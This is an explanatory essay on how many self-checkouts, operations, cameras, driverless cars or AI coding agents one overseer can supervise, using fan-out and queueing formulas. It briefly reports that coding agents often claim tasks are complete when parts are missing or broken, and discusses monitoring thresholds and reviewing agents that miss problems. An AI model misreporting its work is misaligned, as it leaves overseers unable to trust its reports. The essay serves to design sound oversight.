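ECR Retail Loss recommends that retailers record how often each type of alert occurs, how long alerts and customers wait, how many customers leave without paying, which faults recur, and how often staff suffer abuse. The list does not include *interaction time*, which is how long an attendant spends on a lane each time it needs attention. A manager needs both the interaction time and the number of alerts to calculate how many lanes one person can keep running.

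| Measure | Self-checkout machine | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Customers served per hour | Hours spent running, tasks finished |
| Flags per hour | Age checks, tags, weight mismatches, suspected missed scans, failed payments | Requests for approval, questions, errors, finished work |
| Interaction time | From setting off towards the machine to being free again | From opening the session to leaving it, including time spent recalling the task |
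| Waiting time | From the flag to the attendant's arrival | From the agent's request to the developer's return |
| Busiest period | Most flags in any ten minutes, across all machines | Most flags in any ten minutes, across all agents |
| Other work | Customers' questions, audits, cleaning | Planning tasks, combining changes, the developer's own coding |

Recording flags by type lets a manager predict how a change will affect the number of flags. If a store stops selling alcohol through the machines, the manager can subtract the age checks from the total. Dividing flags by customers served lets the manager estimate how many flags to expect on a busier day.

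A machine's log can give the number of flags, but probably not the full time an attendant spends on each one. If the attendant logs in at the machine, approves a sale and walks away, the log may show three seconds for a job that took 20. Someone has to time a sample of visits in person or on video. Some attendants also clear alerts remotely from a monitoring desk, which saves a walk but means they lose a chance to look at the basket. One retailer in the ECR Retail Loss study of 2018 could count these remote clearances and used the counts to find stores that relied on remote clearance too much.

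For agents, too, a short interaction time can mean that the overseer barely looked. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, so a log of two-second approvals is poor evidence of a light workload. Finished tasks also need careful review, since 41% of developers often found that an agent had reported completion when parts of the work were missing or broken.

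Reading speed gives a rough check. Long and colleagues cite a figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single request to Claude, which would take an average reader more than 13 minutes. A developer who closes the session after two minutes has read about a seventh of it at most. That may be enough if she read the right part, but a manager shouldn't assume that proper supervision takes two minutes.

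Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions, so many would have to start a log from scratch. The log should also include problems that never reach the developer. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who let other agents handle routine monitoring and several rounds of review, and step in only when needed. Fewer flags reach these developers, but as with a checkout's alert log, a further fall may mean only that the reviewing agents are missing more problems.

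A customer who waits too long may get angry or leave, but an agent waits silently and wastes only time. Long and colleagues found that developers often overlook an agent's questions and errors. Because of this, long waits are an early sign that a developer has too many agents, but she is unlikely to notice them without a record. The record should show the longest waits as well as the average, which can hide them.

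Averages are most misleading when flags arrive together. Suppose a bank of machines raises 160 flags in a ten-hour day and each takes 40 seconds. On average, flags take up less than 11 minutes of every hour. But if 15 arrive in the ten minutes after five o'clock, answering them takes all ten minutes, and nobody is watching the other customers. A developer can create a similar rush by starting several agents at once on tasks of about the same length, though she can avoid it by starting them at different times.

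## Calculating how many lanes fit one person

A manager who has recorded how often lanes raise flags and how long each flag takes to answer can calculate how many lanes one person has time for. The number is far higher for someone who only answers flags than for someone who must also watch for problems that raise no flag.

### Fan-out

Robot researchers worked out the basic formula in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to direct several robots at once. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, gives the example of an unattended robot that drives in a straight line, making good progress until it meets a tree and stops. *Neglect time* is how long a lane can run acceptably without attention. *Fan-out* is the number of lanes one person can keep running, estimated from neglect time and interaction time.

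Suppose a lane runs for nine minutes before it raises a flag, and the overseer takes one minute to answer it. The lane needs one minute of her time in every ten, so she can keep ten such lanes running. In general, each lane takes up IT / (NT + IT) of her time, where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. Fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

While one lane runs for nine minutes, she can visit nine others, for a total of ten. Ten lanes would keep her busy for the whole hour, and she could keep up only if the flags arrived one at a time, exactly a minute apart.

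Neglect time is also hard to measure where harm can go unnoticed. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot may be approaching its target quickly while driving into a dead end. Similarly, a self-checkout machine appears to be working normally while a customer bags a bottle of wine without scanning it. If a manager measures neglect time from one flag to the next, her figure may be too long, because a lane may need attention well before it raises a flag.

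Olsen and Wood tested the idea in 2004 in *Fan-out*, where groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a simulated maze. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. On average, people kept 1.46 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a way round. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the last figure rose to 9.09. The controls were the same throughout, so the sixfold difference came from the robots' abilities and the difficulty of the maze.

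The formula fitted these results only after the researchers changed how they measured neglect time. They had first timed how long robots lasted when left alone, which gave estimates that were much too high. Real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, and they gave robots short, safe tasks because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

Interaction time also grew with the number of robots. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots down, people kept 4.44 going instead of 1.62, but the calculated effort per interaction was 39% higher. The operators had more robots to choose between and more to remember about each. A manager who times an overseer with two lanes and uses the result to plan for six will therefore probably overestimate how many lanes the overseer can handle.

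*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run by itself from how long its user thinks it can. An overseer who underestimates this time visits the lane too early, and one who overestimates it may leave the lane stuck. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on how many lanes one person can oversee, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the user's estimates get worse. In the paper's experiment, the two most common earlier formulas predicted too many robots. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) again found the new formula from *Fan-Out Revisited* more accurate in a different simulated task, though the formula's developers seem to have run both tests.

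### When lanes have to wait

The original formula assumes that the overseer reaches a lane the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, WT, for drones that need attention and don't get it:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait because the person is busy with another one or has not noticed that anything is wrong. To measure both kinds of delay, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with some flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13.

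Drones spent an average of 264 seconds waiting for the person to notice their problem, compared with 82 seconds waiting while the person worked on it and 35 seconds queuing behind another drone. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only if the person was doing nothing else at the time, so these people had time to look.

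Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The prediction fell least for a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another display highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users spent so long perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones already in trouble. Only three people used each display, so the experiment is weak evidence of differences between displays. Everyone had four drones, so it did not test how people would do with three or six.

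The correction also counts a drone's waiting time as if it used up the person's time, which it doesn't. This penalty makes sense when waiting is dangerous, as for a drone circling over enemy territory, but it is probably too strict for a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question.

### How long flags wait

Waiting time depends on the number of lanes, so a manager can't measure it with four lanes and assume it will stay the same with eight. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to estimate it. The calculation starts from *utilisation*, the share of the overseer's time taken up by answering flags:

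utilisation = lanes × flags per lane per hour × handling time in hours

Take lanes like the one above, each raising six flags an hour that take 60 seconds to answer. Six lanes raise 36 flags an hour and take up 36 minutes of it, so utilisation is 60%. If flags arrive at random and the overseer answers them one at a time, the average wait before she starts on a flag is:

average wait = handling time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

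For six lanes, the average wait is 60 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 90 seconds. The formula assumes that most flags are quick and a few take much longer. If every flag took exactly 60 seconds, the average wait would be half as long.

| Lanes | Utilisation | Average wait | Average wait if a flag stops the lane | Time left to watch each lane, per hour | Observation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 26 seconds | 13 seconds | 14 minutes | 23% |
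| 5 | 50% | 1 minute | 31 seconds | 6 minutes | 10% |
| 6 | 60% | 90 seconds | 43 seconds | 4 minutes | 7% |
| 8 | 80% | 4 minutes | 75 seconds | 90 seconds | 2.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 9 minutes | 96 seconds | 40 seconds | 1% |

As lanes are added, waits grow slowly at first and then very fast. With six lanes, the overseer has 24 spare minutes an hour to catch up after several flags arrive together. With nine, she has six, so she may still be working through one cluster of flags when the next arrives. The ninth lane adds as much work as the fourth, but it more than doubles the average wait.

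With five lanes and a one-minute wait, Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives 9 / (1 + 1) + 1, or 5.5, so one person can oversee five lanes. With six lanes, the wait is 90 seconds and the formula gives 4.6, so six is too many. The original formula gave a limit of ten. The limit of five is close to the five or six machines customary in shops, but only by coincidence, since the flag rate and handling time are invented.

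Real waits are shorter when a flag stops the lane. A machine waiting for an age check or an agent waiting for approval raises no more flags until someone responds, so the more lanes are waiting, the fewer can raise new flags. The fourth column of the table allows for this, assuming that each lane runs for nine minutes on average between flags. At nine lanes, the wait falls from nine minutes to about a minute and a half. However, each lane then runs only 78% of the time, compared with 90% if the overseer always came at once.

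Customers wait longer than average at peak times. Suppose the six lanes raise flags at twice the usual rate for half an hour, and the flags don't stop the lanes. The overseer receives 36 flags and can answer 30, so a customer whose flag comes at the end waits about six minutes. Once flags return to their normal rate, she needs another 15 minutes to clear the backlog, which leaves her no time to watch anyone for 45 minutes in total.

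Other duties count towards utilisation too. If answering customers' questions takes another 15 minutes an hour, in similarly short tasks, it raises utilisation at six lanes from 60% to 85% and the average wait from 90 seconds to nearly six minutes.

When lanes differ, the manager can add up the minutes each one takes instead of multiplying. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulator for such a mixed case, in which one person supervises unmanned aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles.

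Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, a 70% limit would allow seven lanes. The limit is a useful warning against planning to keep an overseer busy all the time, but an overseer with seven lanes would have less than three minutes an hour left to watch each one.

### How much time is left to watch

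*Observation share* is the time left after answering flags, divided by the number of lanes:

observation share = (1 − utilisation) / lanes

When the overseer goes from three lanes to six, her utilisation is still only 60% and customers wait a minute and a half, which most shops would probably accept. But her observation share falls from 23% to 7%, so the added lanes impair her ability to watch well before they impair her ability to answer customers.

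This matters most for harm that is over quickly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard each camera's picture in turn, so a fast intruder is likely to get past while another camera is on the screen. Suppose that once an hour on each lane, a customer slips an unscanned item into a bag in a couple of seconds without triggering a flag, and that the overseer watches one lane at a time and recognises every theft she is looking at. In ten hours with three lanes, she sees seven of 30 thefts. With six lanes she sees four of 60, and with nine she sees one of 90. Adding lanes therefore reduces the number of thefts she notices as well as the percentage.

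A real attendant may do better than this, because she can see two or three neighbouring machines at a glance, and goods left in a trolley stay visible for minutes. She may also do worse, because having free time doesn't guarantee that she will notice a problem. The people in the drone experiment overlooked problems while they had nothing else to do.

Answering flags and watching the machines therefore each limit the number of lanes. Suppose a shop wants an average wait of no more than two minutes and at least six minutes an hour to watch each machine. The waiting target allows six machines but the watching target allows only five, so the shop should stop at five. If it wants 12 minutes of watching per machine, the number falls to three. A shop that considered only waiting time would still choose six, and its customers would have no reason to complain, but the attendant would have too little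 time to watch the machines.

Reducing false alerts helps much more with answering than with watching. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the fan-out model ignores false alarms, although they take up the operator's time. If four in five flags in the example are false and better equipment removes them all, each lane raises 1.2 flags an hour. The two-minute wait would then allow 33 lanes. Six minutes of watching per lane each hour would allow only eight, or ten with no flags at all. If a retailer buys a more accurate detection system and adds machines because the attendant has fewer flags to answer, she could have almost no time to watch any of them.

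### The same calculation for AI agents

An agent that works for 30 minutes and then needs a six-minute review has a fan-out of 30 / 6 + 1, or six. As with the checkouts, this number leaves no spare time. Four agents would take up 67% of the overseer's time, just under the 70% level. With three, she would be busy half the time and could give each agent about ten extra minutes an hour.

Ten minutes of attention achieves less with a coding agent than at a checkout, because agents can write six to nine times faster than a person reads. In ten minutes, a supervisor could read only 2% or 3% of what an agent writes in an hour of continuous work. But unlike a customer's movements, an agent's output stays available, so reviewing it later can still help if the harm is reversible.

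Longer runs let the overseer handle more agents only if review time grows more slowly than the run, for instance because automated tests do part of the checking or because she reads a smaller share of the work. If a run lasts an hour and the review still takes six minutes, fan-out rises to 11. But an agent that works for twice as long usually produces more to check. If the review time also doubles, to 12 minutes, fan-out is 60 / 12 + 1, which is six again. A four-hour run with a 48-minute review also gives six.

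At the other extreme, an overseer who read everything could manage only one agent. What an agent writes in thirty minutes of continuous work takes her three to four and a half hours to read, which gives a fan-out of 1.1 or 1.2. Her six-minute review covers at most about a thirtieth of that output, so a fan-out of six depends on her choosing the right part to read.

The reviewer also needs time to write the next set of instructions. If that takes four minutes on top of the six-minute review, fan-out drops from six to four.

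Some agents can't run for long enough to make overseeing several lanes worthwhile. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a target of 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each review took six minutes and each run took 30, the fan-outs would be about 14 and 18. A company that compared only the systems' accuracy could easily miss this difference in supervision. Both fan-outs are high partly because the target accepts failure in about a quarter of cases.

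A single lane can also contain many agents. In the experiments for *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026), one main coding agent could start up to 20 others, divide the work between them and check what they produced. A person with six such lanes could be responsible for more than 120 agents while dealing with only six. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found that people need to control robots in groups to manage large numbers of them, but that this makes each robot harder to observe and direct. Fan-out counts only the lanes an overseer deals with, so it can stay at six while the work she never sees grows twentyfold.

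### How many agents people run at once

The largest set of measurements comes from OpenAI's logs. Johnston and colleagues measured the most Codex agents each user ran at once during one week in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside the company (67.4% of those with business accounts and 63.9% with personal accounts) never ran two at once. Most of the others peaked at two.

By contrast, only 10.7% of OpenAI's own employees kept to one agent, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point in the week. They know the tools well and face no limits on use, so their use may show what others will do later. But a weekly peak is a poor measure of how many agents someone runs in a normal hour. The researchers counted any overlap longer than 30 seconds, so someone who ran five agents once for a minute counts the same as someone who ran five all week.

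Total running time better measures sustained use. The median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on the day the researchers examined, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day. That equals about nine agents running throughout an eight-hour working day, or about three running day and night, which would be unwatched most of the time. The logs don't record how carefully anyone checked the results.

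Long and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with their usual kind of tools. They had another 20 minutes for six similar tasks with a system that helped them plan the work and showed which agents had finished or needed an answer. With the new system, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the average number of tasks completed rose from 4.19 to 5.69. The number of agents the developers thought they could comfortably supervise in future rose from 2.56 to 4.

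The design of the tasks limited these numbers. Two of the six tasks changed the same file, and another two depended on each other, so there was useful work for only about four agents at once. Olsen and Goodrich call it task saturation when the work runs out before the person's attention does. Developers with more independent tasks might have run more agents.

The experiment also measured only how well developers kept agents working. They did not have to review or merge any code, the work that takes up the time in the 30-minute example. Neither their sense of control nor their sense of how well they could redirect an agent improved significantly. The system probably helped by shortening the time agents spent waiting unnoticed, which was the longest wait in the drone experiment.

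Other numbers come from practitioners describing their own work. Sverker Janson, who directs an AI centre at the Swedish research institute RISE, had seven agents open when interviewed for RISE's *The Control Room for Agentic AI*. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis said people do work this way but can't tell from the rows of text windows what each agent is doing. Willison, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, could review and finish only one significant change at a time, and used his other agents for tasks that needed little thought.

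Osmani puts his limit at three or four agents. He plans two-hour sessions with three agents, and gives each a task whose results he can review in 30 minutes. For those times, the formula gives a fan-out of 120 / 30 + 1, or five. Three agents would therefore take up 60% of his time, just below the 70% level, and four would take up 80%, just above it. He arrived at his limit by watching the quality of his reviews. Six half-supervised agents seemed to get more done, but three gave him more code that he was willing to accept without a second look.

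## Checking the calculation against other supervised work

The calculation predicts that an overseer notices less with each added lane. Usual shop practice and Osmani's experience don't test this prediction. Testing it requires records of what went wrong at different ratios of lanes to overseers, and retailers have almost none. Hospitals keep such records, psychologists have run experiments on people watching several camera pictures, and one driverless car company has published figures on its remote staff. In these sources, one person oversees the equivalent of anywhere from one to more than forty lanes.

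### Anaesthetists covering several operations

In many American hospitals, one anaesthetist, a doctor, is responsible for several operations at once and moves between rooms while a specially trained nurse stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) examined whether patients did worse when the doctor had more rooms to cover, using the records of 578,815 adults who had major operations other than heart surgery at 23 hospitals between 2010 and 2017.

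The hospitals had recorded when each anaesthetist signed in and out of an operation. The researchers used these times to calculate the average number of operations the doctor was covering during each patient's surgery. If the doctor covered two operations for the first hour and four for the second, the patient's ratio was three. These records are much better than the retail data, which include the number of machines in a store but not the number of attendants. However, the average doesn't show that the doctor covered four operations for an hour.

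| Operations the anaesthetist was covering, on average | Patients | Died within 30 days or had a major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

From the top row to the bottom, the rate rises by 0.69 percentage points, or one more patient harmed in every 145. Given the statistical uncertainty, the odds could have increased by anywhere from 9% to 21%. The rate rises by 0.19 points in the first step and 0.50 in the second. Queueing theory predicts this pattern, because waits grow faster as the overseer gets busier, but the study did not measure waits, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

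The percentages allow for differences between patients. The researchers used records of the patient, the operation and the hospital to estimate how likely each patient was to end up in each staffing group. They then compared patients with similar chances who had ended up in different groups. A frail 80-year-old having bowel surgery at a large teaching hospital would therefore be compared with similar patients, not with healthy 30-year-olds having a knee repaired.

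This kind of matching can balance only what the hospital recorded. If a department gives one anaesthetist four rooms only on days when colleagues are off sick, nurses and surgeons may be short-staffed on those days too, and complications could rise whatever the anaesthetist did. High ratios could also seem safer than they are if schedulers give an anaesthetist fewer rooms when a patient looks unwell in a way the records don't show.

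The outcome is also broad. It combines deaths with six kinds of complication: heart, lung, digestive, urinary, bleeding and infection. A 14% rise in this combined rate therefore does not mean that deaths rose by 14%. The study also does not show what the anaesthetist failed to notice, and some infections would have happened however closely anyone watched. Even if the staffing ratio caused the whole difference, about 88% of the patients harmed in the busiest group would have been harmed at the lower ratio too.

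*JAMA Surgery* published the study and later printed letters about it from Hermanides, Schober and Avis (2023) in Amsterdam and Niño, Raffán and Madrid (2023) in Bogotá. Kheterpal, Burns and Mashour (2023) replied for the research team.

Research on surgeons whose operations overlap was more reassuring overall. *Association of Overlapping Surgery With Perioperative Outcomes*, from 2019, found no significant difference in deaths or complications across all patients, although the overlapping operations took longer. But among patients already at high risk, 5.8% died when surgery overlapped, compared with 4.7% when it did not. An average over all lanes can hide harm in the riskiest ones. Sachin Kheterpal, the senior researcher on the anaesthesia study, similarly suggested in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that patients with complex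 conditions or high-risk operations may want to ask how their anaesthesia team works. For the same reason, a developer might run four agents that edit test files but only one or two that can change a live database.

The anaesthesia study is the best evidence that outcomes worsen as one person oversees more work at once. It covers no more than four operations at a time, each with a skilled person already present, whereas a self-checkout lane has only the customer, who may be causing the problem. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* reports that the researchers excluded operations in which the senior anaesthetist gave the care directly.

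### Security staff watching several cameras

A guard monitoring camera pictures does the watching part of an attendant's job, usually with much less walking. Tickner and Poulton ran early experiments in 1973, and security guidelines later drew on them to set a limit of 16 pictures per person. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, reviewed about 40 later publications and found the guidance disappointing. The firmest limits they found, from field experiments by Wood and Clarke, were 16 pictures with little movement and nine with a lot. Wood and Clarke recommended a single active screen for reliable detection of a target, with the others blank until an alarm.

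Sulman, Sanocki and colleagues (2008), in *How Effective is Human Visual Surveillance Performance?*, directly measured how detection falls as one person watches more displays. They divided a computer monitor into either four or nine small displays, each with two to four moving objects. Participants had to respond whenever an object entered a small forbidden square in the centre of a display. They missed 20% of these events with four displays and 60% with nine. They also missed more when two or three events came close together.

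If every display had the same number of events, people watching four displays caught 3.2 displays' worth and people watching nine caught 3.6. The events they missed rose from 0.8 displays' worth to 5.4, nearly seven times as many.

These results can also be used to correct the calculation of observation share, which assumed that the overseer watches one lane at a time. If people could watch only one display at a time, they would have caught 25% of events with four displays and 11% with nine. They caught 80% and 40%, roughly as if they could follow three and a half displays at once. The next table applies this correction to the earlier example, with six one-minute flags and one quick theft an hour at each machine.

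| Lanes | Thefts in ten hours | Noticed if she watches one lane at a time | Noticed if she can follow three and a half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 7 | 21 |
| 6 | 60 | 4 | 14 |
| 9 | 90 | 1 | 3 or 4 |

The attendant does much better under the new assumption, but she still notices fewer thefts as the number of machines grows. The figures in the last column are also on the high side, because Sulman's participants saw every display on one monitor, looked for simple targets, and had nothing else to do. An attendant has to turn round to see some of her machines, and a hand slipping a packet of ham into a bag is harder to recognise than an object entering a square.

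Other experiments help explain why extra screens do so little. In a traffic control trial that Schreibers and colleagues describe, ten operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder. They spotted objects more reliably when checking one picture at a time than when checking four together, although it took somewhat longer. In another experiment, operators dealing with an incident had an additional screen for spotting new ones. They found the extra screen comfortable, but it did not improve their performance. What feels manageable to overseers may therefore be a poor basis for setting a ratio.

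People also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports experiments in which people watched simulated footage from several cameras for two hours. Participants missed about 45% of threats when the footage contained two, and 25% when it contained 25. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as a person brandishing a knife. A developer may therefore be worse at recognising harm when agents rarely cause it than when they often do, even with the same number of agents and the same time to watch them.

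Real control rooms often far exceed the experimental limits. Schreibers and colleagues cite one in which three operators by day and two by night shared 1,100 camera views, about 370 and 550 each. After an operator spotted an incident and called the police, they turned to other cameras at once instead of following it until the police arrived, because the other views had been unattended for too long. Another study in their review found that operators with more than 100 cameras mostly react to reports from others instead of looking for incidents, and are substantially less likely to detect one themselves.

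Some security systems plan for this by using sensors to detect intruders and leaving the guard to judge whether each alarm is real. In IPVM's *How Many Cameras Can One Monitor?*, Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a textbook on protecting buildings, explains that such a system can have "as many cameras as needed". Sandia, an American national laboratory, gives the guard four monitors in the systems it designs. One shows the video from the most urgent alarm, and the others show a live picture of the same area, the next most urgent alarm and whatever the guard chooses.

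The number of cameras one guard can oversee then depends on how often the alarms sound and how long each takes to judge, and watching adds no separate limit. But an intruder who trips no sensor will probably never appear on the guard's screen.

### Remote staff who help driverless cars

Driverless car companies have taken this arrangement furthest. Their cars can send a request to a remote centre when they encounter something unusual, such as a blocked road or oddly placed traffic cones. A person there looks at the car's camera pictures and answers a question or suggests a path. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies about this work, including how many vehicles each person handles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described its safeguards without giving a ratio, and May Mobility and Waymo treated their ratios as confidential.

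Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, Not Control* (2026). These figures give a rough ratio of one person to 43 cars.

This figure overstates how many moving cars each person serves, because part of the fleet is always parked, charging or under repair. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, or an average of 24,000 an hour. If a car in service averages 15 miles an hour including stops, a plausible speed for a city taxi, about 1,600 were on the road at once, or 23 for each assistant. The ratio may also have changed since February. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was in 13 metropolitan areas by September and still did not publish exact fleet sizes.

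Even 23 is far more than anyone recommends for self-checkouts, in large part because nobody has to watch the cars. Waymo told the senator in its letter that its assistants do not monitor any car or group of cars for trouble. A request goes to a shared pool of assistants, and one with the right training answers it, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Tesla's assistants likewise connect to a car only when software assigns them a request. They can be more involved than Waymo's, since Tesla lets them drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

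If a request takes 30 seconds and each car sends two an hour, a car needs one minute of attention an hour. One person could then serve 42 cars and be busy 70% of the time. The request length and rate are invented, because the companies keep the real figures secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

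Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit on how often its cars can ask for help. The cars covered about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty. An assistant who is busy 70% of the time with 30-second requests can answer 84 an hour, or one for about every four miles driven. A ratio of one assistant to 43 cars can therefore work even if the cars need a person quite often, as long as each answer is quick. Waymo says that better software has greatly reduced requests per mile, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

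Figures from Motional, another of the seven, suggest how fast such work can shrink. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car around an unusual stationary obstacle, and by 2026 only 6% did. If other kinds of request stayed as common as before, the total fell by almost nine-tenths. But the figures are shares, not counts, so the other kinds may also have become more common.

Sharing the work among many assistants also shortens waits. When one overseer is busy 70% of the time and flags arrive at random, seven flags in ten wait. If 70 people share a queue and each is busy 70% of the time, all of them are busy for only about three requests in 1,000. This assumes that any assistant can answer any request, but Waymo's assistants handle only the types they have passed a test for. A shop with one attendant cannot get this benefit, but a large shop with two banks of machines could get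 some of it by letting both attendants answer flags from either bank.

A shared queue helps much less when many cars need help for the same reason. A power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights could make hundreds of cars request help within minutes. Zoox, which also runs driverless taxis, told the senator that it tracks in real time how busy its assistants are. If necessary, it adds staff, moves work to another centre or takes cars out of service, much as shops close machines when they lack staff, though shops have less data to guide them.

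A slow answer is usually safe because the car can stop. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds to a request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars typically come to a controlled stop before requesting help, and if an assistant can't resolve the problem, the company may send someone in person. A stopped car can still block traffic or strand a passenger, but the danger does not grow with each second of delay, as it could for a patient under anaesthetic.

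### Problems that a car fails to report

A high ratio of cars to assistants shows that the company has enough people to answer the requests cars send. But like a checkout's alert log, the ratio doesn't account for requests that a car should have sent and didn't. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting new situations they have no script for. A car may recognise some of these as unusual and stop, but it could also misclassify one as ordinary and drive on.

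Passengers, other drivers or the police may notice when a self-driving car makes a mistake, and Tesla's passengers can request help. Waymo's cars alert staff within about a tenth of a second of detecting a collision, but by then the harm has happened. An AI agent working alone on a program has no passenger, so its mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

Answering a request doesn't guarantee a good result either. Markey's office describes an incident that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, examined in 2026. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The seven companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The car requested help and a person responded, so the incident would have looked like a success in a log that recorded only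 requests and response times.

Crash records are better evidence of what the cars fail to report, since they include crashes whether or not the car sent a request. Waymo told the senator that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. That is a strong result for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the remote staff contributed, or whether it would change if each had twice as many cars. It also leaves out violations that injure nobody, such as passing the school bus.

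### Why the numbers differ so much

The jobs differ in how often a lane needs the person, how long each interruption takes, what happens if nobody comes, and who has to notice that something is wrong.

| Overseer | Lanes per person | How often a lane needs them | Time for each interruption | If nobody comes | Who notices a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetist | 1 to 4 operations in the study | Not recorded | Probably minutes | The nurse copes alone and the patient may deteriorate | The nurse, and the doctor when present |
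| Guard watching live pictures | Guidelines allow up to 9 or 16 | All the time | Continuous | The incident goes on | The guard |
| Guard answering sensor alarms | No fixed limit | At each alarm | A look at the video | The intruder goes on | The sensors |
| Remote assistant for cars | About 43, including parked cars | Secret | Usually seconds | The car can pull over | The car |
| Self-checkout attendant | Usually 5 or 6 | Several times an hour | Seconds to minutes | The sale waits, but unscanned goods may leave | The machine or the attendant |
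| Developer with coding agents | Often 3 | At each question, error or finished task | Often minutes | The agent waits, but an unreported mistake stays in the work | The agent or the developer |

The anaesthetist and the remote assistant both rely on someone or something in the lane to call them. The anaesthetist still has far fewer lanes, probably because a patient in trouble can need the doctor for a long time and can't safely wait, as a parked vehicle can. Guards are no longer limited to nine or 16 pictures once sensors take over detection.

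The shop example can show how large these effects are. If the average wait can be at most two minutes and the attendant spends 12 minutes an hour watching each machine, she could oversee three machines. In the next table, her job becomes more like a remote assistant's, one change at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Lanes |
|---|---|
| The original example | 3 |
| The machines detect every problem, so she no longer has to watch | 6 |
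| Each flag takes 30 seconds instead of 60 | 16 |
| Each machine raises three flags an hour instead of six | 32 |
| Lanes can safely wait five minutes on average instead of two | 36 |

The numbers are illustrative, but modest changes in the four conditions raise the number of lanes from three to three dozen. These changes could account for most of the gap between a shop or an operating theatre and Waymo's remote centre, even without any benefit from sharing a queue. The longer wait adds only four lanes here. It helps more in a rush, when some lanes wait much longer than five minutes and the overseer needs to know that they are safe.

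Without the first change, halving both the number of flags and the time they take would raise her limit only from three machines to four. Coding agents can usually wait safely, as driverless cars can, and better agents may also send fewer requests and make them quicker to answer. But as long as the developer has to find the mistakes that an agent doesn't report, those improvements will let her oversee only a few more agents.

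## Deciding how often the system should call for a person

Someone has to decide how far a bagged item's weight can be from the expected weight before a self-checkout calls the attendant. With a limit of five grams, the machine might stop for a damp lettuce, while a limit of 100 grams could let a customer bag a packet of razor blades unscanned. Software that screens an AI agent's actions can similarly give each action a risk score and call the overseer when the score passes a threshold. The threshold determines how many flags each lane raises, and therefore how many lanes one person has time to oversee.

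### What moving the threshold does

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling real signals from noise, distinguishes two properties of a detector. Its sensitivity is how well its scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Its threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is the score at which it flags an action. Harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so a lower threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alerts. The detector needs better sensitivity to catch more harm without raising more false alerts.

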